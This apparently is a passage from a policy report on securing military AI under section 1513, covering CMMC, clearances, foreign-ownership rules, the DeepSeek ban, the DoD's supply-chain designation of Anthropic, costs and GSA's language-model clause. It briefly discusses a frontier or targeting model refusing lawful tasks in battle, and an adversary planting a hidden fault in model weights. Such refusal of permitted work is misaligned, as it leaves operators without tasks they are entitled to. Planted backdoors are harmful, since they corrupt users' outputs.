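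### Building an AI framework on a suspended programme

Congress told the DoD to build the section 1513 framework as an extension of existing programmes, including CMMC. The suspension doesn't cancel that instruction. CMMC's regulation is still in force, and the DoD can extend it along with the programme's levels, scoring method and database. For now, though, the programme lacks the independent check. The most capable systems need that check most, because a leading intelligence service will look for gaps that a company overlooked or chose not to report.

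The DoD's reasons for the suspension mostly don't apply to the suppliers of those systems. Google and OpenAI can afford an assessor. The complaint about cost is fair for some small makers of specialised models, but the DoD could pay for the few assessments that involve a top-tier system. It could also use its own assessors, who can hold the clearances needed to learn which attackers a supplier faces. Checking the eight companies with agreements for classified networks would be a small task compared with certifying tens of thousands of contractors.

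The DoD's current authority to assess contractors would not be enough, though. Medium and High assessments measure compliance with NIST SP 800-171 on systems that hold covered defense information, so under the current clause, government assessors visiting model A's developer would inspect the 50 laptops. An AI clause would have to give them access to the places where the weights are, and a list of requirements to test there.

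The task force's preferred reform, clearer marking, also wouldn't protect the weights. It would reduce the amount of information that counts as CUI, which would help small manufacturers, but section 1513 calls for protecting assets that were never CUI. Both aims can be met if the AI clause applies whenever a company possesses covered AI technology, whether or not the government owns any of the information in it. The clause should apply to subcontractors on the same basis, since the present rule doesn't cover those that don't need the DoD's data.

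Davies objects that CMMC protects data but ignores the equipment on contractors' production lines, and she wants the reformed programme to make that equipment more resilient. If the DoD is prepared to extend CMMC beyond CUI to cover factory machines, it can hardly argue that CUI must remain the limit for model weights.

She also wants to replace occasional inspections with continuous checks, because "compliance doesn't equal security". Section 1513 likewise lists continuous monitoring among the framework's subjects. This is the right direction for AI, because a developer may change its models and staff access many times in the three years between assessments. But if the company runs the monitoring and reports only its conclusions, the DoD is still relying on self-assessment. For top-tier systems, DoD assessors would need to see the underlying records, such as who copied the weights and how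 much data left the building, and occasionally test whether the monitor raises an alarm.

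## Clearances, foreign ownership and banned suppliers

The DoD relies on rules about contractors' staff, owners and suppliers to address risks that logging can't detect. For example, a log can show which employee copied a model's weights, but not whether that employee works for a foreign intelligence service or made the copy at a foreign investor's request. The strictest of these rules apply only to classified work, so they often don't cover the commercial laboratory where a developer trained its model.

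### How a company gets a facility clearance

A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. The requirements are in 32 CFR part 117, the rulebook of the National Industrial Security Program, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them for the DoD. A government office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that the company needs classified information for particular work.

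The company must be organised under US law, sign a security agreement with the DoD and disclose its foreign ties. It must also appoint a senior manager responsible for overall security, a security officer and an insider threat official, all of whom need personal clearances. Other directors often don't need one if the company formally excludes them from classified information. The company needs further approval for its storage and computers before it can keep classified material on its premises.

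A corporate group can put its classified work in one subsidiary and formally exclude the parent company from access to it. That makes sense for a manufacturer whose parent has no use for the secrets. But at an AI developer, the parent may hold the base weights outside DCSA's supervision while the subsidiary protects a fine-tuned copy.

### Staff vetting and insider threats

Employees who handle classified information need personal clearances. The company requests a background check, and the employee fills in a long questionnaire on matters such as foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Government investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether to grant the clearance. Automated checks of criminal and financial records continue for as long as the employee holds the clearance. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify. A foreign citizen with an unusual skill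 may receive a limited authorisation for specified information, no higher than secret.

Part 117 also requires an insider-threat programme. The company must bring together information from its different offices and report a likely threat to the government. For example, the payroll office may notice that an engineer is in debt, a project manager that she has requested access to an unrelated project, and the network team that she copied files at midnight. Each may think little of it without knowing the rest. The company must also monitor activity on its classified computers, and train cleared staff before they get access and every year after that.

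A researcher who works only with commercial base weights may never go through government vetting. The DoD could use the section 1513 framework to extend vetting and insider-threat duties to everyone who can copy the weights of a top-tier model. RAND's SL3 measures limit direct access to a few dozen people, so the government could vet that group without investigating everyone at the laboratory.

Vetting alone is a weak defence. The CIA engineer who copied the agency's hacking tools in 2016 was a US citizen with a clearance.

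### How the DoD limits a foreign owner's influence

A contractor is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has power over it that could put sensitive work at risk. A company that wants a facility clearance discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, which covers foreign shareholders with 5 per cent or more, foreign directors, foreign debts and income from abroad. If DCSA finds FOCI, the company can't get the clearance until it and DCSA agree on how to limit the foreign interest's power.

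| Foreign investor's position | Usual measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Holds shares but can't appoint a director | Board resolution | The board formally bars the investor from classified information |
| Can appoint a director but doesn't control the company | Security control agreement | The investor keeps its director, and cleared US citizens on the board oversee security |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a limited say, but the most sensitive information may need extra approval |
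| Controls the company and gives up its say | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares |

These measures work best against formal powers such as votes and board seats. They are less effective if an investor also supplies the company's chips or buys much of its output, because managers may try to please that investor without being told to.

### The proposed rule for unclassified contracts

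On 7 May 2026 the DoD proposed extending ownership reviews to many contracts that involve no classified information. Congress had required this in the defence act for fiscal year 2020. According to the proposal (Federal Register, 2026), foreign adversaries have used the lack of such reviews to gain access to sensitive unclassified information and technology.

The rule would apply to contracts and subcontracts above $5 million. Bidders would file Standard Form 328 and contact details for their foreign beneficial owners, the people or bodies that ultimately own a stake. Contracting officers could award, modify or extend a contract only if the company had "eligible" status in DCSA's online system. MSLaw Blog's *Proposed DFARS Rule Would Expand Foreign Ownership Disclosure* describes this as a gatekeeping role for DCSA. DCSA would recommend measures to address risk, but the DoD office responsible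 for the contract would decide whether to require them, according to the law firm Bradley's *Unclassified Defense Contractors*.

If a company concluded that a change might put it under FOCI, it would have three business days to report the change. If DCSA then warned of a risk, the company would have ten business days to begin a plan. It would have 90 days to carry out the agreed measures. Ninety days is reasonable for rewriting shareholders' rights but very long for protecting weights, which a thief could copy in a day. The DoD should require the company to cut off the investor's access to sensitive systems at once and allow it to make the legal changes later.

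The DoD estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57 per cent of them small. It started from the 3,774 companies that win relevant awards in an average year and assumed two bidders per award and five subcontractors per bidder. The resulting total counts the subcontractors but not the bidders. However, many of the subcontracts are probably worth less than $5 million, so the true total could well be lower. The DoD also estimates the cost of the paperwork but not of the measures to limit foreign influence, which could be the larger expense.

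Commercial products and services are exempt unless a designated senior official determines that a contract poses a risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. The DoD had not chosen this official when it published the proposal. The exemption could cover much of the AI that the DoD buys, because developers license similar models to the public. It may also become more important. According to King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA* (2026), the 2026 defence act makes commercial buying the practical default, and programme offices need senior approval to conclude that no commercial product is available.

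The $5 million threshold also fits AI poorly, because a frontier model licensed for $2 million could require the strongest security under section 1513 but no ownership review. The DoD could fix part of the problem with a standing decision that every commercial contract for a top-tier model poses a national security risk. It would need a separate rule to cover contracts below $5 million.

The comment period closed on 6 July with 36 comments. Bradley later reported that the rule was still not final and that its effect on existing contracts was unclear. The law firm Reed Smith points out that companies that have never held a clearance would have the most to prepare, since many have no process for tracking foreign owners.

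### An AI company with foreign investors and researchers

Suppose a foreign state fund owns 12 per cent of the shares in the US developer of frontier model A and can appoint a director. A foreign pension fund owns 3 per cent and has no special rights. Of the developer's 500 researchers, 200 are foreign citizens. The DoD offers the company $20 million for work on the model.

| Work for the DoD | Ownership review | Foreign researchers |
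|---|---|---|
| Tuning on classified data | Required now; probably a security control agreement for the state fund | Normally excluded |
| Custom unclassified tuning | Required if the proposed rule takes effect | Allowed unless another rule or the contract restricts them |
| Standard commercial licence | Exempt unless the senior official decides otherwise | Allowed unless another rule or the contract restricts them |

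The proposed rule defines a foreign interest as any foreign government or company and any person who isn't a US citizen or national. All 200 researchers are therefore foreign interests, including those with permanent residence. This doesn't put the company under FOCI, because a foreign interest must also have the power to influence its management or operations in a harmful way. A foreign chief scientist might have that power, but an ordinary researcher usually doesn't. The rule would therefore do more to stop a state fund from ordering a technology transfer than to stop a researcher from copying a file.

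Excluding foreign researchers from the whole laboratory would be a much broader restriction, though the risk of theft is real. In 2024 the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked at Google, with stealing files about its AI chips and data centres while secretly involved with Chinese companies. But one case doesn't show how many thefts a citizenship rule would prevent, and foreign intelligence services can recruit Americans too.

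Restricting work to citizens could exclude many researchers. The research group MacroPolo estimated that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. First degrees are only a rough guide to citizenship, and some of the Chinese graduates may have become Americans, but few laboratories could replace such a large group quickly. Model A's developer would lose 40 per cent of its researchers, some of whom would probably join competitors abroad and take their knowledge of its training methods with them.

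A narrower rule would provide most of the security with far fewer drawbacks. The developer could allow only cleared citizens to do classified tuning, and individually vet the few people who can copy the base weights, whatever their nationality. Other researchers could run experiments without being able to read or export the weights. The DoD would need to write any citizenship requirement into the contract, because US law generally bars employers from rejecting refugees and many permanent residents over citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it.

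### The ban on AI from hostile countries

Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act bars the DoD from acquiring or using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its owner High Flyer, and companies from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Congressional Research Service reports that the secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterintelligence. The DoD needs some such exceptions because it has to run an adversary's model to learn how it behaves.

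Contractors and subcontractors may not use banned AI to perform DoD contracts either. King & Spalding says this part of the ban covers DeepSeek and any company that High Flyer wholly owns, funds or supports, or in which it has a stake of at least 20 per cent. The firm doesn't mention AI from other Chinese companies, but a cautious contractor would keep it out of DoD work too. The ban partly makes up for section 1513's exclusion of contractors' own AI tools, because it prohibits an engineer from using DeepSeek's coding assistant to write software for the DoD.

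The government has also excluded DeepSeek under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), a general law on risky technology suppliers. The Department of Homeland Security issued an order for civilian agencies in July 2026 and published it in October. Contractors must check their civilian contract work, including work done by subcontractors, for DeepSeek products and report any they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

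The DoD and the director of national intelligence each issued an order to exclude and remove DeepSeek AI, in addition to the civilian order. Only the civilian order covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology, and the DoD gave no reasons for its order, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The DoD order's narrower scope is odd, since the department's systems are more sensitive than most civilian ones.

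ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) summarises Homeland Security's reasons, which included DeepSeek's storage of data in China, the possibility that Chinese authorities could obtain it, and security flaws in the company's iPhone app. These are good reasons to avoid the app, but they don't apply to someone who downloads the weights and runs them on an isolated American server. The better argument against using the weights is that DeepSeek could have planted a fault that ordinary tests would miss.

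Derived models are harder to ban. DeepSeek publishes many of its weights, so another company can fine-tune them and sell the result under a new name. Without a record of the product's origins, a contractor may not know that it has bought a model built on DeepSeek's. The functional bill of materials in Representative Bynum's proposed amendment would help provide that record.

### The designation of Anthropic

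The DoD has also used its supply-chain powers against an American company. Anthropic was the first developer to put a frontier model on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025 the DoD insisted that the company make Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the company's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

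On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, but also that it would continue to serve the DoD for up to six months, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* recounts. The formal designations followed in early March under two laws:

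- 10 U.S.C. 3252 applies only to the military. It covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and the DoD need not notify the company or let it reply.
- 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of FASCSA, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. A company normally has 30 days to respond, according to Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?*, but Hegseth cited an urgent national security interest and acted immediately.

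The DoD argued that it couldn't depend on Claude. Anthropic had trained restrictions into the model that stopped it performing some government tasks, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas military operation. The department feared that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", in the appeals court's words, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

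Anthropic maintained that Claude was not ready to be used safely in either disputed area. It argues that Congress wrote FASCSA to deal with hostile foreign actors, that Hegseth bypassed the law's safeguards of notice and a chance to reply, and that he was punishing the company for its public statements on AI safety.

### The rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because each law has its own route to review.

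| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporary order in Anthropic's favour |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court | Refused to suspend the FASCSA designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Set aside the designation under section 3252 |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the FASCSA designation by 2-1 |

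In August Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 requires an adversary and doesn't cover a company that enforces contractual limits in good faith. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In her introduction, she described the government's record of reasons as "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)).

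The D.C. Circuit majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulating it under FASCSA, whatever the motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority still considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk designation.

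The two courts applied different laws, so they could disagree about the scope of the risk. Their disagreement about retaliation is harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the DoD excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the 2-1 split and the broad reading of FASCSA make a rehearing plausible.

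Contractors still can't use Claude in DoD work. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the FASCSA designation applies only to DoD procurement, so it doesn't stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated customers.

### Technical security or terms of use

The dispute was mainly about terms of use. In an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. Circuit traced the designation to a refusal by Anthropic. In its September ruling, the court identified the contract term Anthropic had refused as the reason for the exclusion. The six-month transition also suggests that the DoD didn't expect imminent sabotage, although it may have accepted some risk because it had no replacement ready.

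The DoD has apparently accepted similar limits from another supplier, OpenAI, which says its DoD contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This weakens the argument that such limits are in themselves a security threat. It doesn't prove that the DoD treated the two companies unequally, because the wording and enforcement of their terms may differ.

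Still, the DoD had a legitimate concern about reliability. If a targeting model refused a lawful task during a battle, the effect would be the same as an outage. The DoD can reduce this risk by testing models on realistic missions, refusing updates it hasn't tested, and keeping a second model ready. These precautions make sense with any supplier, because most commercial developers train their models to refuse some requests. If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, the DoD could designate almost any of these developers.

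The broad reading also makes the designation less useful as a security warning. DeepSeek and Anthropic are now both excluded under FASCSA, DeepSeek over data security and ties to China, and Anthropic over restrictions on what its model will do. If officials use FASCSA orders as evidence when they rank systems under section 1513, they should record the reason for each order so that they don't mistake a contract dispute for evidence of espionage or tampering.

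## Commercial models, cost and delay

Frontier model A, the hypothetical general-purpose model in the earlier rankings, is the hardest system to secure because its developer sells it to the public as well as to the DoD. The DoD can keep its copy in a guarded, isolated building, but the developer holds identical base weights on its commercial servers, and a thief will target whichever copy is easier to steal.

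### Three ways to secure a shared model

The DoD could secure only the military installation, require the developer to secure every copy, or pay for a separate military model.

| Approach | Benefit | Cost | How current the model stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the military installation | Protects military tuning, data and prompts | Lowest, and mostly under the DoD's control | Behind the public version while the DoD installs and tests each release |
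| Secure every copy | Also protects the base weights | High, and mostly on the developer's public business | As current as the public version, but both may come out later |
| Build a separate military model | A theft from the public service doesn't give away the military weights | Highest for a general model | Falls behind unless the DoD keeps paying for new versions |

Today's contracts most closely resemble an approach that secures only the installation, because a supplier's duties depend on where the model runs. Mondaq distinguishes between models that run in a defence agency's or prime contractor's environment, in an environment the customer controls, and in the supplier's own online service.

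While they waited for FedRAMP approval, which is often slow, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to civilian agencies in 2025 through clouds such as Microsoft's and Amazon's, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Agencies got the models sooner but had to rely on the cloud providers' security.

To secure every copy, A's developer would have to harden its public service. If one copy can serve 500 people at once and a million are online at the busiest hour, the developer needs 2,000 running copies. Armed guards and isolated networks suit a few copies in one building, not a public service of that size, and a tight cap on outgoing data would cut off paying customers. The developer could keep its stored and training copies in the strictest facility and run the rest on chips that keep weights encrypted in use, but those chips don't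 yet withstand attacks by a leading state with physical access to them.

To build a separate general model, the DoD would have to repeat the developer's training. Training a model with a trillion weights would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the final training run would cost $125 million, before staff, data and failed experiments. The DoD could afford that once, but if better methods keep halving the necessary computing power every eight months, a competitor could match the model two years later for about $16 million. The DoD would therefore have to train new versions regularly, and it would compete with commercial laboratories for the researchers to do so.

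By the same arithmetic, separate models make sense for narrow tasks. Training the submarine detector takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly $8 of computing on the same chips. Nearly all of its cost comes from collecting recordings and paying specialists, and no public customer needs a copy.

A separate general model would also leave some of the danger, because attacks on one model often work on another. An enemy could practise on the public model and then try the same methods on the military one.

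For model A, the main risk is that a rival gets the base weights, and only securing every copy reduces that risk. The broad reading of section 1513 would allow the DoD to require this. For a model whose base weights don't belong in the top tier, securing the installation should be enough.

### Dependence on a few developers

The DoD has limited power to demand security for every copy of a frontier model, because few companies can build one. Its 2025 contracts with four developers were worth up to $200 million each. If securing a developer's public service cost $300 million, the developer could reasonably prefer to lose the contract.

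Agencies face a realistic risk of losing a supplier. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the government, added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main contract schedule. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that civilian agencies lost Claude about six months later because of Anthropic's dispute with the DoD. The dispute was unrelated to how well the model worked for those agencies.

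A strict security rule could have the same effect if a developer refused to accept it. Developers would be more likely to accept the rule if the DoD imposed it on all frontier suppliers at once, so that none could undercut the others by neglecting security. The DoD could also pay part of the cost, but developers might then wait for public money before taking measures they would otherwise pay for themselves.

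### What the cost-benefit test counts

When the secretary imposes security requirements on covered entities, Congress requires him to consider the costs and benefits to the DoD and to US national security and technological leadership. He must also weigh slower AI development and deployment against lower security risks, including those the DoD takes on by using commercial software.

As far as feasible, the requirements must allow for "trade space analysis", which means comparing options that trade one aim against another. For example, officials might compare a set of measures that removes 9 units of risk but delays model A by three months with another that removes 5 units and causes no delay.

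The secretary has to weigh these effects but doesn't have to show that the benefits exceed the costs, express either in dollars or publish the comparison. A contractor's expenses are not listed separately, but they count if they raise the DoD's prices, drive suppliers away or slow development.

The United States can lose its technological lead through theft as well as delay, so the comparison should include both the lead a security measure saves and the lead it loses through delay. Suppose A's developer is 12 months ahead of its closest foreign rival and a theft would wipe out that lead. In the original example, the annual chance of a successful theft was 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 per cent. If a measure cuts the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.05, the annual chance of theft falls to 3 per cent. The measure saves 9 per cent of 12 months, or about 1.1 months of lead a year. It would make up for a single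 one-month delay within a year, but would take almost three years to make up for a three-month delay.

This probably overstates the harm from a theft, because a rival with A's weights would still have to learn how to train the next model. The harm from delay also depends on which release the measure delays. If only the military version comes out late, the developer keeps its lead over foreign rivals, and the harm is that troops use an older model in the meantime.

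### Risk removed per dollar

Officials can compare measures for different systems by how much risk each removes. The measure for A cuts the chance of a successful theft from 0.2 to 0.05, which removes 0.6 × 0.15 × 100 = 9 units of annual risk. A measure that cuts the chance of a successful attack on model B, the targeting model, from 0.3 to 0.15 removes 0.3 × 0.15 × 60 = 2.7 units.

The measure for B may still come first, because it removes more risk per dollar if it costs less than 30 per cent as much as the measure for A. The costs in the table are invented, and the last two rows split A's measure into a cheap step and an expensive one.

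| Measure | Risk removed | Cost | Risk removed per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve B's chance of 0.3 | 2.7 | $9 million | 0.30 |
| Cut A's chance from 0.2 to 0.05 | 9 | $90 million | 0.10 |
| Step one: delete A's surplus copies (0.2 to 0.12) | 4.8 | $5 million | 0.96 |
| Step two: new buildings and chips (0.12 to 0.05) | 4.2 | $85 million | 0.05 |

If the DoD has to buy A's measure whole, choosing by units removed per dollar can be a mistake when the budget is fixed. B's measure removes more per dollar, but $90 million would let the DoD either protect A and remove 9 units, or protect B for $9 million and remove 2.7. The remaining $81 million wouldn't be enough to protect A as well.

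Splitting the measure gives a better plan. The DoD would pay first to delete A's surplus copies and then to protect B, removing 7.5 units of risk for $14 million. The buildings and chips come last because they remove the least risk per dollar. However, they may be the only defence against a leading state, and officials would have to order them years ahead.

The figure of 9 units is correct only if the measure covers every copy of A. Suppose 80 of A's 100 points of loss come from the base weights and 20 from the military tuning. If the DoD makes the same improvement only at its own installation, it removes 0.6 × 0.15 × 20 = 1.8 units, less than it would by protecting B.

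The ratios also don't account for how attackers respond. The attacker in the earlier example makes one attempt at the best target. Protecting A alone lowers that attacker's expected gain only from 20 to 18, and protecting B alone doesn't lower it at all, but protecting both lowers it to 9, the value of the best remaining option. Against an attacker who can adapt, the two measures are worth much more together than either is alone, so the DoD shouldn't stop after the one with the better ratio.

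### What compliance costs contractors

No official estimate of what section 1513 will cost seems to be public. The nearest evidence comes from CMMC.

The DoD estimated in its 2024 rule that CMMC would cost companies and the government a total of $4.0 billion to $4.2 billion a year, depending on the discount rate, as GAO reports. The defence supply base has more than 220,000 companies, according to the rule (Federal Register, 2024), so the average is about $18,000 a year per company. The DoD later expected its contract rule to affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, about two-thirds of them small, according to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*. Using that figure, the average would be about $12,000.

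For Levels 1 and 2, these figures leave out the cost of the security measures. The DoD counted only the cost of preparing for an assessment, going through it and affirming the result, because the underlying requirements had been binding since 2016 and 2017 and companies should already have paid to meet them. For Level 3, it included the cost of the security measures because those requirements were new. An AI clause would also create new requirements, so the DoD should use its Level 3 method to estimate the cost.

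The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small companies, gives much higher figures. SBA (2026) puts the total cost for a small firm at up to about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. If the two groups of firms are otherwise alike, the outside assessment accounts for about a third of the cost. Firms would still bear the rest without it, because they must meet the security requirements either way.

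SBA's figures deserve some caution because it campaigned to suspend CMMC's next phase and its announcement doesn't break them down. Its Office of Advocacy had also told the DoD that the official estimates were too low, according to NCMBC's *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Small Business Impacts Roundtable* (2026). That criticism is fair if it concerns the full cost of security, which the DoD had deliberately left out.

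SBA also warned that more than 120,000 small firms would have depended on only about 100 approved assessors, or about 1,200 firms for each. The queue would have been shorter than this suggests, because some of those firms could have assessed themselves. The DoD had also planned to phase in outside assessments, expecting 135 in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth.

Lyndon Lattie told a House hearing in November 2026 that his five-person company, SmartCert, had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. That is almost $40,000 per employee. The quote is only a third of SBA's figure, and one quote can't show what a typical firm pays. Lattie opposed weakening the rules because "the threat is real", MeriTalk reports.

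At the same hearing, Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer, explained why her firm can't keep sensitive data away from small subcontractors. A company that heat-treats metal parts needs the full engineering drawing, because the drawing is useless without the sensitive details. If such a company can't afford to comply with the security rules, it may leave the supply chain. Lattie and another witness proposed secure online environments where suppliers could work with sensitive data without building their own systems. The DoD could similarly provide a shared, well-protected site where small makers of specialised AI could train their models.

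These costs may not predict those of a frontier developer. A five-person firm has to hire consultants and learn rules that a large developer's security staff already know, and it has little revenue to pay for this. If A's developer spends $125 million on a training run, even $593,800 is less than half a per cent of that.

But the developer's largest costs, which are secure buildings, special hardware and lost time, hardly appear in CMMC. If a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $2 per chip per hour, one idle day costs $4.8 million, about eight times SBA's figure for a small firm. If extra approvals take up 5 per cent of 500 researchers' working time, the developer loses the equivalent of 25 people. The DoD should therefore ask frontier developers to estimate their idle time and lost work, and should check the estimates, since developers have an obvious reason to overstate them.

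### Strict rules now or faster delivery

Supporters of strict early requirements can argue that the DoD can relax a rule that proves too demanding but can't take back stolen weights. Secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, so if the DoD waits for proof of theft before it starts, it will be years late.

Nobody knows for certain which measures would stop an attack by a leading state, so a detailed rule written now could commit developers to the wrong equipment. Strict requirements also don't guarantee compliance. Legal 500 reports that ILC's alleged failures lasted almost seven years under requirements already in its contracts. The DoD could decide early which class of attacker a system must withstand and leave the choice of equipment until later. Regular simulated attacks by the DoD's own testers would then show whether the developer had met the requirement.

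People who want faster delivery worry that troops can't use a model while it is under review, and that a rival may put a similar one into service first. MeriTalk reports that when the DoD suspended CMMC's next phase, it claimed that compliance was forcing innovative companies out of defence work and would "delay the delivery of critical capabilities to the warfighters". MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* reports that Davies also cited a severe shortage of assessors. Rapid progress in AI also reduces the value of secrecy, because a stolen model may be outdated within a year or two.

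However, if an intruder keeps access to a developer's network, they can steal each new version, and faster development would help the rival almost as much as the DoD. The evidence that companies are leaving also comes from small suppliers, who may have no other way to avoid the cost. It doesn't show that Google or OpenAI would leave. Davies herself calls cybersecurity critical, especially given advanced AI threats, in SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

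Deadlines are easier to set for individual measures than for security as a whole. A developer can delete surplus copies of its weights, require two people to approve new copies and record who uses them without postponing a release, so the DoD has little reason to delay requiring these steps. Measures that need new buildings or chips should have later deadlines, which the DoD should announce now so that developers can place their orders. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, requested similar phased deadlines for GSA's new clause on language models.

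### GSA's clause for language models

The GSA clause is a current example of contract duties written specifically for AI. GSA issued the first draft on 6 March 2026 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). After a second draft in June, the final clause took effect on 19 October. It applies when GSA buys a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally and products in which the model is incidental (Mondaq, 2026, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*).

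MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describe the main duties. A contractor must:

- keep government data separate from other customers' data, and normally store and process it only on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorised services;
- report incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovery, send daily updates until it resolves them, and preserve evidence for 90 days;
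- give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the model;
- disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request;
- delete government data and any weights tuned for the government when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

Almost all of these requirements protect the government's data. The June draft would have imposed duties on developers, operators, integrators and service providers according to their roles. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that industry objected, and that Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause largely takes that approach, since prime contractors pass its duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

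Under section 1513, the duties would have to apply to the weights as well. If a thief copied A's base weights from a server with no government data on it, the GSA clause probably wouldn't require the contractor to report it. The clause covers tampering better, because altered weights could corrupt the model's answers, which count as government data, and the contractor must report incidents that may affect the integrity of that data.

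Mondaq notes that GSA left logs out of its definition of a model's outputs. But GSA also defined "government usage context", which FedScoop describes as information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works. That second definition may still protect the most sensitive logs.

Legal 500 warns that integrators are responsible for meeting the clause even when another company controls the model. An integrator that learns of a new version only on the day of its release can't give 30 days' notice, so it needs a contract that requires the developer to tell it earlier. The notice period could also delay military use. If the DoD copied GSA's rule and received notice on release day, it couldn't start using the model until day 30. To meet the 30-day objective in the House draft, it would have to finish its security tests during the notice period.

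Open models need different treatment because an integrator can download one without dealing with its developer. PSC had said that the June draft's duties for developers of open-weight models were unworkable. In the final version, GSA exempted fully open models from the rules on foreign control that prime contractors pass down, if the developer publishes the architecture, weights, code and training data. A model doesn't qualify if its developer publishes only the weights. The distinction is sensible because outsiders can at least search published training data for poisoned examples.

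It is too early to tell whether the clause will drive suppliers away. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the changes but thought parts of the clause could still hamper companies that want to sell to the government, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. GSA did limit one financial risk. If it ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs can't exceed 25 per cent of the order.

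The clause applies to GSA's purchasing, so it doesn't automatically cover contracts the DoD writes itself. It could apply to a DoD office that buys a model through GSA's schedule. The DoD could also borrow some of its wording for section 1513, such as the duty to delete tuned weights.

The DoD could also copy GSA's procedure, which took seven and a half months from the first draft to a clause in force, compared with almost six years for CMMC. GSA saved time by issuing the clause as a class deviation, after two rounds of public comment on the drafts, and leaving the formal rule for later. The DoD already uses class deviations to run CMMC, so it could use one for a first AI clause. But officials can withdraw a deviation more easily than a formal rule, and a developer may hesitate to spend $300 million on buildings and chips to satisfy a clause that could disappear within a year. A deviation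 is therefore best for measures that developers can take quickly and cheaply, while expensive measures need a formal rule.
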